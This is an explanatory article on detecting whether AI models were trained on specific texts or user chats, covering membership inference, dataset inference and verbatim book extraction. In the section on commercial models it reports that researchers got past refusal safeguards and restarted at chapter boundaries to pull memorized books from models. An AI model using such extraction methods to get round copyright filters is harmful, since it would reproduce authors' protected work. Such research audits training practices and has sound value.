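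This test works only if the theory can't reach the model another way. Many chatbots carry information from one conversation to the next through account memory, so the test needs an account that has never contained the theory. Custom instructions, uploaded files and shared project folders can also supply it. A friend who has heard the theory may give it away in the prompt. Web search should be off because a chat can be public without its owner realizing. In the summer of 2025, people found that Google had indexed thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link.

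Dates can weaken a suspicion that a model was trained on private chats. In January 2023, Business Insider reported that an Amazon lawyer had warned employees not to give ChatGPT confidential information after seeing outputs that closely matched existing material. But OpenAI had finished training the underlying model in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released and employees could type anything into it. The model received small updates after the release, so training on employees' chats can't be ruled out, but public material or a good guess is a much more likely explanation.

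The dates don't settle the enzyme dispute. Mestre's team had used Claude regularly for three years, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), and Yoon and colleagues describe using Anthropic's latest models. Mestre's team may therefore have shared its findings before Anthropic finished training the model used in the search. Anthropic could repeat the search with a version that predates the relevant chats. If that version also picked out ART, it would show that Claude didn't need the chats to find it. A failure would be less informative, because an older model might be worse at biology.

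### When many users have the same private theory

In 2025 many unconnected users of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, had long conversations about spirals, recursion and an AI that had awakened. The writer Adele Lopez collected examples from online forums and found the same vocabulary in many of them. Some users posted prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chats.

The similar theories of spirals that people developed with ChatGPT more likely came from a common tendency of the model, helped along by the prompts that people were copying, than from OpenAI passing one user's theory on to strangers. Someone who had developed such a theory might easily have concluded otherwise. Models can drift toward such subjects even without a user. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely to each other, they often turned to consciousness and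 spiritual themes.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a model repeating one person's private theory to strangers because it was trained on that person's consumer chatbot conversations. Such cases could have gone undetected, because outsiders can't search the training data. If someone claims this happened to them, a coined term, a mistaken calculation or an odd sequence of steps would be much better evidence than a shared theme, provided that it had never been public and that the model didn't produce it before the person shared it.

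### Which chats developers can train on

Whether a developer's own rules allowed it to train on a chat depends on the type of account, the user's settings and the terms in force at the time. The table shows the rules for ordinary consumer accounts in late 2025.

| Developer | Default | How to opt out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chats can be used for training | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" |
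| Google | Adults' Gemini chats can be used | Turn off the activity setting |
| Anthropic | Chats can be used; the setting was already on when existing users were asked to choose | Turn off the model improvement setting |
| Meta | Chats with Meta AI can be used | No equivalent switch for US users |

By default, OpenAI and Anthropic excluded business accounts and API requests from training. Opting out generally doesn't remove a chat from a model that has already been trained on it. Developers revise these terms, so anyone who suspects misuse should keep a dated copy of them and a screenshot of the opt-out setting.

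Anthropic introduced its policy in the autumn of 2025, while Mestre's team was using Claude. Before then, it generally did not train on consumer chats unless users sent them as feedback or its safety systems flagged them. In 2026, Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts. That is hard to reconcile with a policy that allows such training, unless Anthropic meant only the model that ran the search.

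Even if the setting that allows training on chats was on, the developer may not have used a particular chat. If it did, the user may have given permission unknowingly by leaving the default unchanged.

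## Can membership inference prove that a text was used?

A model trained on a novel may give the novel's sentences a slightly higher probability than it otherwise would, even if it never repeats them. Membership inference is a family of tests that use such traces to guess whether a given item was in a model's training data. Researchers first used these tests to study privacy, for example whether someone could learn from a medical model that a particular patient's record was in its training data. More recently, researchers have proposed using the tests as evidence in copyright disputes. The tests perform poorly on large language models, and even a much better test would be hard to use as proof that a model was trained on a text.

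### From a score to an accusation

Each test computes a statistic, a number that describes how the model responds to a text, and flags the text as training data if that number falls on the suspicious side of a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. False positives matter most in an accusation, so researchers often report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or 5%.

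The simplest statistic is the loss, which measures how improbable the text is under the model. The tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, drops the minus sign and averages the results. A token with a probability of 50% contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% contributes 4.6. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. Training lowers the loss on training texts, so a low loss is a possible sign that the text was used.

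The trouble is that predictable text has a low loss anyway. The table compares two invented sentences of ten tokens each.

| | Stock phrase, not in the training data | Novelist's sentence, in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of eight ordinary tokens | 90% | 40% |
| Probability of each of two surprising tokens | 2% | 10% |
| Loss over all ten tokens | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Loss over the two least likely tokens | 3.91 | 2.30 |

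A loss threshold of 1 wrongly flags the stock phrase and misses the novelist's sentence. The Min-K% test averages the loss over only the least likely tokens, here the bottom 20%. With a threshold of 3, it classifies both sentences correctly, although the numbers in this example were chosen to favor it.

Another way to account for predictability is to subtract the loss that a second model, the reference model, gives the same text. If a similar model that was never trained on the novel has a loss of 1.9 on the novelist's sentence, then the first model's loss of 1.19 is surprisingly low.

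The likelihood-ratio attack extends this idea to many reference models:

1. Train 128 models, each on a random half of a large collection, so that about 64 of them are trained on the text and 64 are not.
2. Record each model's loss on the text and fit one bell curve to the losses of the models trained on it and another to the rest.
3. Measure the suspect model's loss on the text.
4. Divide the height of the first curve at that loss by the height of the second. The result is the likelihood ratio.

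Suppose the losses average 1.8 with the text and 2.0 without it, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A suspect model with a loss of 1.8 has a likelihood ratio of about 7.4. Flagging every model with a loss of 1.8 or less would catch half of those trained on the text and wrongly flag 2.3% of those that weren't. But if training lowered the average loss by only 0.02, the same threshold would catch just 3.6% of the models trained on the text. That is hardly better than flagging models at random, and real language models are closer to this second case.

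### What access the tests need

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Loss or Min-K% | The probability the model gives to each token of the text |
| One reference model | The same, plus a similar model that was not trained on the text |
| Likelihood ratio | The same, plus the data, training method and computing power to make many models |
| Multiple-choice quiz | Only the model's answers |

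Anyone can get the token probabilities from a model whose weights are public, but commercial interfaces have returned less information. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) noted in *DE-COP* that Claude returned only text, which rules out Min-K%. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) reported in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* that OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens. That is enough to score a multiple-choice answer but not to run Min-K%, which depends on unlikely tokens that a list of 20 often leaves out. Companies change what they offer, but an author who wants to run a loss-based test on a closed model may well need a court order or the developer's cooperation.

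Researchers are still looking for better statistics. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses signals from inside the model, which requires even more access, while *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) describes a test that does not require access to the model's internals.

### Early successes came from the comparison texts

Measuring a test's error rates requires some texts that were in the training data and some that were not. When a model's training data is secret, the easiest way to find texts that were not in it is to take ones published after training ended. WikiMIA, a widely used dataset, did this with Wikipedia articles about events, taking the training texts from before 2017 and the others from after the start of 2023. The best published test identified 43.2% of the older articles at a false positive rate of 5%.

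Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, beat that score without using a model. They flagged an article if every date in it was before 2023, which caught 52.3%. A simple program that looked at which words an article contained caught 94.7%. On each of seven other published sets, a method that didn't use the model also beat the best published test, though sometimes by a fraction of a percentage point.

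One of these sets compared famous books with books first published in 2023 or later. The word-based program separated them with an AUC of 91.4%, while the best published test, run on GPT-3, reached 88.0%. (Guessing would score 50%.)

Even texts posted a month apart can be told apart. Scientific papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those posted in February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a label used in submissions to a computer vision conference.

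These results mean that the published scores are not evidence that the tests detect training, though they don't prove that the tests detect nothing. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed more directly what Min-K% was detecting by replacing the older articles in a WikiMIA-style comparison with Wikipedia articles held out of the training data. Neither group had been used in training, so a sound test should have scored about 50%. Min-K% scored 70%, with the held-out articles looking like training data.

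### Near chance in fair comparisons

A fair comparison requires training texts and outside texts drawn at random from the same source. This is possible with the Pythia models because their training collection, the Pile, has a public held-out portion. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. For the largest model on the whole Pile, loss had an AUC of 51.3%, Min-K% 52.1% and a reference model 55.8%. Computer code was the main exception, with scores of up to about 70%.

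Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. First, about one pass through an enormous collection leaves little trace of any single text. Scores rose when they tested models that had made more passes. Second, texts outside the training data share much of their wording with texts in it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a held-out Wikipedia article also appeared in the training data. For medical papers, the figure was 41.0%.

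The tests might also have failed because they were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running the likelihood-ratio attack at a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, each with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on data from the same collection as the target model's. No outsider could do this for a commercial model, so the results are a rough upper limit on what an outsider's test could achieve on models like these.

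The attack did better than chance, but not by much. For models trained in one pass on a typical amount of text for their size, the AUC ranged from 54.7% to 69.9%. Ten passes over the same data raised it to 79.7% for one model.

In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be training data had actually been used. Half of all the candidate texts were training data, so a random selection of 1,000 would have included about 500. Being on this list therefore multiplies the odds that a text was used by about 2.5. If the estimated chance that a developer used a particular novel was 10% beforehand, such a result would raise it to only about 22%.

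For many texts, the membership inference result could also change with the random order of the training data. The same text could be classified as used for one model and unused for another, even though both were trained on exactly the same texts.

None of the 713 texts was practical to extract. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts to recover with 90% confidence. Membership inference can therefore detect traces too faint for extraction, which is its main attraction, but it makes many mistakes on traces that faint.

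It is unclear how far these results apply to the largest commercial models. With a fixed amount of data, larger models were easier to test. When the data grew along with the model, as it usually does in practice, there was no steady trend with model size.

### Why a better test would still not be proof

Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even with a much more accurate test. They imagine a developer who has collected the novel along with the rest of the training data and flips a coin just before training. If the coin lands on tails, the developer removes the novel; otherwise, it stays in. To prove that the novel was used, its author has to show that the finished model's behavior would be very unlikely if the coin had landed on tails.

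Let T(f, x) be the test statistic for text x under model f, and suppose the test flags a text when this value is below a threshold τ. The false positive rate the author needs is the probability that T(f, x) < τ, where x is fixed as her novel and f varies over the models that training without it could have produced. Outsiders can't train such models because they lack the data, the exact method and the money.

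Testers therefore run the test on the one finished model, using other texts that were not in its training data, and count how many are flagged. But the author needs to know how often the test would flag their own text across many models trained without it. The two rates can be very different. In Zhang and colleagues' toy example, the true rate is 50%, but the easier measurement gives 0% because no other text has a loss low enough to be flagged.

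The substitution would work if the author had picked her text from a set of alternatives, each with an equal chance of being picked, and if her choice had affected nothing else in the training data. If a model wasn't trained on her text, the text would then have a 1% chance of ranking among the most suspicious 1% of the set. Random strings planted in a document can meet these conditions. Zhang and colleagues consider three ways of finding alternatives to an ordinary text and reject all three.

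Texts published later are the obvious choice for comparison, but they differ from the target in date, subject and style. The blind tests on Wikipedia articles show that these differences can badly distort the results.

A more careful tester can correct for this by comparing texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date. Other researchers tried this on OpenLLaMA, an open model with data up to February 2023, using scientific papers from February and March. Their best test identified only 2.5% of the February papers at a false positive rate of 1%. This may be partly because developers often collect a source well before a model's official cutoff, in which case the training data would include none of the February papers. The method also can't be used on texts that have been online for years, such as a novel published in 2015, and these are the texts a model is most likely to have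 memorized.

The last option is to compare the published text with unpublished drafts, which the developer cannot have had. But a published version is usually more polished than its drafts, and its publication influences what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have called him "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of her books would still assign the published version a higher probability than the Osborne version, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from other pages. A fair comparison would require replacing his name across the whole web, undoing his influence on popular culture and retraining the model.

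This last objection is much stronger for a famous book than for one that sold a few thousand copies. Few other web pages would quote or discuss an obscure novel, and most of its paragraphs would not appear on any of them. Its author could also test passages without invented names. She still couldn't say exactly how large the remaining effect was, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but it would probably be small.

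Their argument rules out a guaranteed error rate, but the tests can still have some value as evidence. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not, and they routinely weigh evidence with unknown error rates. A well-designed test could strengthen a case that already has other support, as long as nobody presents its result as a measured chance of a false accusation.

### Flagging a text's neighbors

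Even when a test detects a real trace of training, it may identify the wrong item. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, studied image classifiers and found that the tests often flagged unseen images that closely resembled a training image. The false positive rate for these similar images was up to several thousand times the rate for the dataset as a whole. The tests were better at finding a memorized group of similar images than at finding which image in the group had been used.

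Rezaei and Liu imagine a court case in which an investigator tells the judge that a test with a very low false positive rate has flagged certain private pictures. The developer responds with similar pictures that cannot have been in the training data, and the test flags those too, giving the judge good reason to dismiss the case. Rezaei and Liu compare this with firearm matching, where examiners' false positive rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5% when studies stopped guaranteeing that the right gun was among the candidates.

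For a space opera, the relevant false positive rate is the rate among other space operas that the model was not trained on. A rate measured on a mixture of web pages could be far too low.

Tests on language models can also miss text that was used in training. Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the words in training texts, and the tests often classified the altered texts as unseen, sometimes more confidently than they did texts the model had not been trained on. If a developer trained on a badly scanned copy of the novel, a test on the author's clean copy could fail to detect that the novel was used.

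### Adding up many weak signals

Defenders of membership inference reply that an author doesn't need to be right about any single paragraph. Maini and colleagues agree that tests on individual texts are close to random guessing. They propose testing a whole collection, such as all the chapters of a book, in a method they call dataset inference:

1. The author supplies passages that she thinks the developer used, along with similar passages that the developer cannot have had, such as unpublished drafts.
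2. The tester runs many membership tests on part of each set (52 in their experiments) and fits a formula that gives the most weight to the tests that separate the two sets best.
3. The tester applies the formula to the passages that were set aside, so that it can't succeed just by fitting quirks in the first part.
4. A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sets differed only by chance. A p-value below 0.1 counts as a detection.

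On Pythia models, the method distinguished training text from held-out text in all 20 parts of the Pile. It gave no false positives when both sets were held-out text. A thousand passages were enough in every case, and about a hundred were enough for more than half of the parts.

Weak signals can add up across many passages. If a test's AUC on single passages is 56%, the average scores of the two sets differ by about 0.2 standard deviations. With 1,000 passages in each set, the standard error of that difference is about 0.045 standard deviations. The gap is about 4.5 times the standard error, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 250,000 tries.

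But every other difference between the two sets adds up in the same way. If the published chapters are better edited than the drafts, and this alone shifts the scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the p-value is just as small. Testing more passages gives stronger evidence that the sets differ, but it doesn't show why, just as more reports of an odd name don't show where it came from.

Dataset inference is a good answer to the complaint that careful comparisons have too little statistical power. But it still needs passages that differ from the suspect ones only in whether the developer could have used them, and these are hard to find. It also doesn't account for a published book's influence on other texts, which an unpublished draft lacks.

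Later experiments suggest that these are serious problems in practice. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) applied the method to blog posts and found that small differences in subject matter were enough to produce false accusations. It also points out that a dishonest author could supply mismatched comparison text on purpose. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) notes that suitable comparison text may be impossible to get because the source of the original material is no longer available, for example if an author has died and left no drafts.

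*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that needs only the text a model produces. It produced few false positives at its chosen threshold. In the results the paper discusses in detail, though, false positives were most common for books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old works. The paper suggests that the books' familiar literary style may have caused these errors.

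The most extensive check so far, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026), tested dataset inference and two other methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The three methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). Dataset inference did best, with 105 of 144 (73%). It was right in 28 of 32 cases (88%) on the Pythia models but 77 of 112 (69%) on the others.

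Dataset inference was less reliable on OLMo 2, whose developers had used the training questions from one school mathematics benchmark but not those from two other benchmarks. It flagged the training questions from all three, at all three model sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues think that the training and test questions in a benchmark may differ in difficulty or style, and that the method detected this difference rather than training. It also missed a set of medical exam questions in all seven medical models trained on that set.

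Another method, the remedy proposed for the blog posts, trains a small model on the author's text and uses it to write the comparison passages. It was right in 12 of 32 cases with 2,000 passages per collection, and in 23 with almost the whole of each collection to learn from. A novel of 100,000 words contains only about 800 passages of 120 words, so a novelist would probably have too little text for this method.

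### The paywalled O'Reilly books

In the best-known attempt to apply such methods to a commercial model, Rosenblat and colleagues tested whether OpenAI had trained its models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of programming books. O'Reilly offers the start of each chapter and all of chapters one and four as free previews, and keeps the rest behind a paywall. OpenAI had no license for the books, so evidence that a model was trained on the paywalled text would suggest that OpenAI had obtained it without authorization.

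The researchers used the quiz that Duarte and colleagues had designed. For each paragraph, they gave the model the original and three paraphrases written by Claude, and asked it to pick the version that appeared in the book. They repeated each question with the options in all 24 possible orders, because models tend to favor certain positions. They then averaged the scores for each book and compared older books with books published after the model's training data ended. Because the original and its paraphrases cover the same subject, a difference in topic between old and new books should matter less than it did with the Wikipedia articles.

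On paywalled text, the AUC was 82% for GPT-4o, 56% for the smaller GPT-4o Mini and 54% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The GPT-4o result compares 19 older books with 5 newer ones, which makes 95 pairs. An AUC of 82% means GPT-4o scored higher on the older book in about 78 of those pairs. With so few books, the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 96%.

Only the difference between a model's scores on old and new books counts as evidence. GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time even for the newer books, when guessing would be right 25% of the time, so it is good at telling human writing from a paraphrase whether or not it was trained on the text. Duarte and colleagues had presented a score of nearly 80% on *The Hobbit* as a sign that ChatGPT was trained on it, but a similar score from GPT-4o would be very weak evidence.

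Rosenblat and colleagues ran several checks:

- When they shuffled the labels "old" and "new" among the books 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the shuffles gave a result as strong as GPT-4o's.
- Leaving out any single book kept the AUC between 79% and 87%.
- Paraphrases by two other models gave results at least as strong on a smaller sample of paragraphs.
- GPT-4o Mini had the same cutoff date and took the same quiz but showed almost no difference between old and new books.

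The comparison with GPT-4o Mini makes it less likely that the books' ages alone explain the result, but it can't rule this out, because a smaller model might be worse at detecting any difference, whatever its cause.

In another check, the researchers divided the books at false cutoff dates. Dates before the real cutoff gave AUCs of 53% to 58% for single paragraphs, compared with 63.5% for the real cutoff. We would expect this difference if OpenAI had trained on the older books, but it could be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the real cutoff runs from 50.4% to 75.0%.

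Some false dates after the real cutoff gave even higher scores, which led the researchers to discover that two of their five "unseen" books had been partly available before the cutoff as early drafts on O'Reilly's platform. Only the other three were certainly unseen. If OpenAI trained on those drafts, the true difference between old and new books is larger than the study measured.

The effects of publication are a problem here too. The older books had been out for at least ten months before the cutoff, and some for more than three years, so readers had time to quote them on forums, copy their examples into code collections and summarize them in blog posts. Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o could have learned parts of the books from quotations or from text that users pasted into their queries.

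GPT-4o also seemed to recognize paywalled text better than the free previews, for which the AUC was 64%. The way OpenAI might have obtained the books doesn't easily explain this, since a pirated copy would contain both parts and the web would contain more of the previews. The gap may come from differences in the writing, because the previews are largely chapter introductions. When the researchers compared paragraphs on either side of the paywall in the same chapters, the gap disappeared.

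One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, is the publisher's chief executive, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work. The researchers disclosed both facts in the study and released their scores and code, but not the text of the books.

The study gives reasonable grounds to suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on some of the paywalled text. All the books were in LibGen, a large pirate library, so OpenAI could have obtained them there. But the result rests on five newer books, two of them doubtful, so it can't show which books OpenAI used or where it got them. A long word-for-word passage from a paywalled chapter would be much stronger evidence, and OpenAI's own records could settle the question.

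## What does recovering long passages prove?

A tester can give a model the beginning of a passage and compare what it writes next with the original. If the two match for long enough, the model has almost certainly memorized the passage, so some copy of it was in the training data. Researchers have recovered nearly whole books this way. But a match seldom shows which copy the developer used, and many books can't be recovered even from models that were trained on them.

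### Measuring the chance of a match

In the standard test, a researcher gives the model 50 tokens from a document and has it write the next 50 at temperature 0. The test succeeds only if its 50 tokens, about 38 words, match the original exactly. This gives a yes-or-no answer from one attempt, whereas people usually use models at higher temperatures and can try as often as they like.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) introduced a definition of extraction that allows for repeated tries. A passage counts as extractable if the probability that the model reproduces it at least once in n tries meets a chosen threshold. If the chance on each try is q, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)^n. A passage with a 1% chance per try therefore has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of appearing at least once in 100 tries.

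Rearranging the same formula shows that reaching a chosen probability of success P takes log(1 − P) divided by log(1 − q) tries (*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). For a 95% chance of seeing the 1% passage at least once, that is about 300 tries.

If the model's weights are public, researchers can calculate q without generating any text. They run the passage through the model once, read off the probability of each correct token and multiply the 50 probabilities. Even if every token has a 90% probability, the product is only about 0.5%.

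Exact matching misses passages that the model reproduces with a word or two changed. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. A Llama model had a 14.3% chance of continuing the passage exactly, but at least a 35.8% chance when two slightly different versions were also counted. One of those versions was its answer at temperature 0, so the standard test would have recorded a failure. In a larger test on Wikipedia text, allowing small differences raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

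### Books in open-weight models

The most detailed measurements for individual books come from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book, computed the chance that it would produce the next 50, then moved forward ten characters and repeated the test. For *The Great Gatsby*, this meant about 27,000 tests.

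A passage counted as extracted if the chance of generating it was at least 0.1% per try. The researchers calculated coverage, the share of the book's text, counted in characters, that lies in at least one extracted passage. The table shows coverage at three stricter thresholds for two books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both books.

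| Model | Book | At least 1% per try | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

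*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized more than any other model in the study, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% at the 0.1% threshold. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 could be extracted from that model, yet it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average for a whole collection is therefore of little use to either side in a dispute about one book.

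Models of similar size also differed widely on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for a Qwen model and 3.9% for a DeepSeek model.

In this test the researcher keeps supplying the true text, so high coverage doesn't mean that someone could read the book by prompting the model. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried a harder test on *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and then prompted it with its own output, adding a chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. It wrote out the 304-page book almost perfectly, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is an exact match.

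### Books in commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually train it to converse rather than to continue a text, and they add filters against reciting copyrighted works. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether books could still be recovered from four such models in August and September 2025. Their procedure had two phases:

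1. They gave the model part of a book's opening, usually the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. They went on only if one unbroken match covered at least 60% of the missing part. Two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, first required getting past safeguards.
2. They repeatedly asked the model to continue, without giving it any more of the book, until it refused, signaled the end or used up the allotted number of requests.

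The measure of success was near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in long matching blocks and in the right order. A program found identical runs of words, joined runs separated by very small gaps, and discarded any block with fewer than 100 matching words. Since this minimum is well above the usual 38 words, a chance resemblance is very unlikely to count.

The table's first row gives near-verbatim recall for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The other rows give the length in words of the longest block recovered from each of four books.

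| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, share recovered | 95.8% | 4.0% | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| *Harry Potter*, longest block | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| *Frankenstein*, longest block | 8,732 | 474 | 448 | 275 |
| *The Hobbit*, longest block | 8,835 | 205 | 571 | 1,816 |
| *A Game of Thrones*, longest block | 1,091 | 0 | 138 | 836 |

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, but a small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4% of *Harry Potter* that GPT-4.1 reproduced is about 3,200 words.

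Some attempts failed completely. None of the four models got through the first phase with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance by Courtney Milan. GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones* but then wrote its own version, which had the right characters in roughly the right scene but no long match with the novel's text. This isn't extraction, though the novel's author might reasonably object to it. The model could have learned the scene from summaries and fan pages.

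Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly report the best single run, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorized. GPT-4.1 always refused to continue at some point, often at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they started again at the beginning of each chapter, so the refusals had been hiding memorized text.

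As a check, the researchers tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and the attempt failed in the first phase every time. This is reassuring but limited, because the second phase never ran on a book the models couldn't have memorized. The main protection against false matches is the 100-word minimum.

### How long a match has to be

Whether a match is evidence of training depends on how often the model would have produced the same words without training on them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured this for OLMo 2, whose training data is public, in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026). They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from articles dated after that data was collected, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and had it continue the text at temperature 0.

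With ten-token continuations, the model matched 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones. With 50-token continuations, it matched 37 training passages (0.74%) and only one new passage, which turned out to have been in the training data in some form.

The likelihood ratio for a ten-token match is therefore only about 4, no higher than in the invented example of the novelist's repeated name. For a 50-token match, the ratio is at least 37, which would raise a 10% probability that the model was trained on the text to at least 80%. The true ratio is higher because the only match counted as false wasn't actually false.

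Each additional token strengthens the evidence only if it is hard to predict. A model that had never been trained on a text but gave each correct token a 95% probability would reproduce a 50-token passage about 8% of the time.

A model is extremely unlikely to reproduce prose from a new novel by chance. The same researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books in its training data, each paired with a later book by the same author. After they removed quotations from older works, the model's chance of producing any given 50-token passage from the later books was at most 10^-21 per try. The 0.1% threshold used in the book study is a billion billion times higher.

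Luck isn't a serious explanation when a model produces, in a few hundred tries, a long passage that isn't quoted outside the novel it comes from. Developers sometimes argue that a model that chooses words at random will eventually reproduce any text, like a monkey at a typewriter. But if the chance of producing the passage is 10^-21 per try, someone making a thousand requests per second would need, on average, more than twice the age of the universe to see it.

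The comparison also shows how much memorized text a realistic search would miss. In *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the text lay in passages that were more probable than anything new in the paired book, but a search could recover only 12.3% word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. The 68.5% figure depends on a single comparison book, but raising the probability threshold 100,000-fold lowered it only to 55.6%.

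### Matches that don't count

The tester has to exclude any words that the prompt supplied. When Cooper and colleagues told a version of OLMo 2 to repeat Wikipedia passages, it repeated 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of new ones exactly. A detailed prompt can give away the answer less obviously. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) invents a prompt that mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a trip down to the marsh. A good writer could turn that into "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and match eight words of a book without having read it.

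Researchers also have to exclude predictable text. Boilerplate is a related problem, because a model may really have memorized it, but from thousands of sources. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), many of the documents that a small OLMo model could complete word for word were software licenses. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama could reproduce the copyright notice in a 2025 novel published after the model had been trained, along with some popular quotations, but nothing else among roughly 62,000 passages.

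A model that can complete a famous quotation from a book may have learned it elsewhere. Microsoft's Phi-4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it could complete four short passages from *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. All four were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Someone who tested only those pages would have wrongly concluded that Microsoft had trained the model on the book.

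The best test passages are therefore ones that people are unlikely to quote, such as a page of ordinary description from the middle of a chapter. An author can first search the web for each passage and leave out any that appear elsewhere.

### Completing text that was removed from training

A model can sometimes complete a passage whose exact text was not in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by training models twice. They first trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then looked for documents whose first 25 tokens led the model to produce the next 25 exactly. They found 151,598 such sequences for the model with 1.6 billion parameters. They deleted every exact copy from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

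The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. When the researchers searched the original data for a random selection of these, they found near-duplicates of every one, with different punctuation or one changed word, that the deletion had missed. The model could have learned the sequences from these copies, so its completions are only weak evidence that a model can complete a passage without training on it or a near-duplicate.

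The researchers then deleted more aggressively, removing any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. The share of target sequences that the new model could still complete fell to about 1%, and these were mostly patterns a model can work out, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had creatively composed the missing text.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took texts of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have been trained on, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. One method replaced every other token with a random one. A model fine-tuned on these versions could reproduce the original exactly, even though no version preserved two consecutive tokens from it. Larger models generally did better. A developer could in principle use such methods to train on a book while truthfully saying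 that no passage from it appears in the data.

These results matter more for the definition of "trained on" than for the novelist's case. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* counts near-duplicates as training data because the model has been trained on their content, which seems right for most purposes. If a developer trained only on a badly scanned copy of her novel, few people would say the developer hadn't used the book. The sequences in the first experiment were also short, and nothing in it suggests that a model could assemble a thousand words of a novel in order without training on the novel or something very close to it.

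The finding matters for a developer who deletes a disputed file and retrains the model. If reposts and excerpts remain in the data, the model may still reproduce parts of the book, but that wouldn't prove the developer had kept the file.

### Which copy the model learned from

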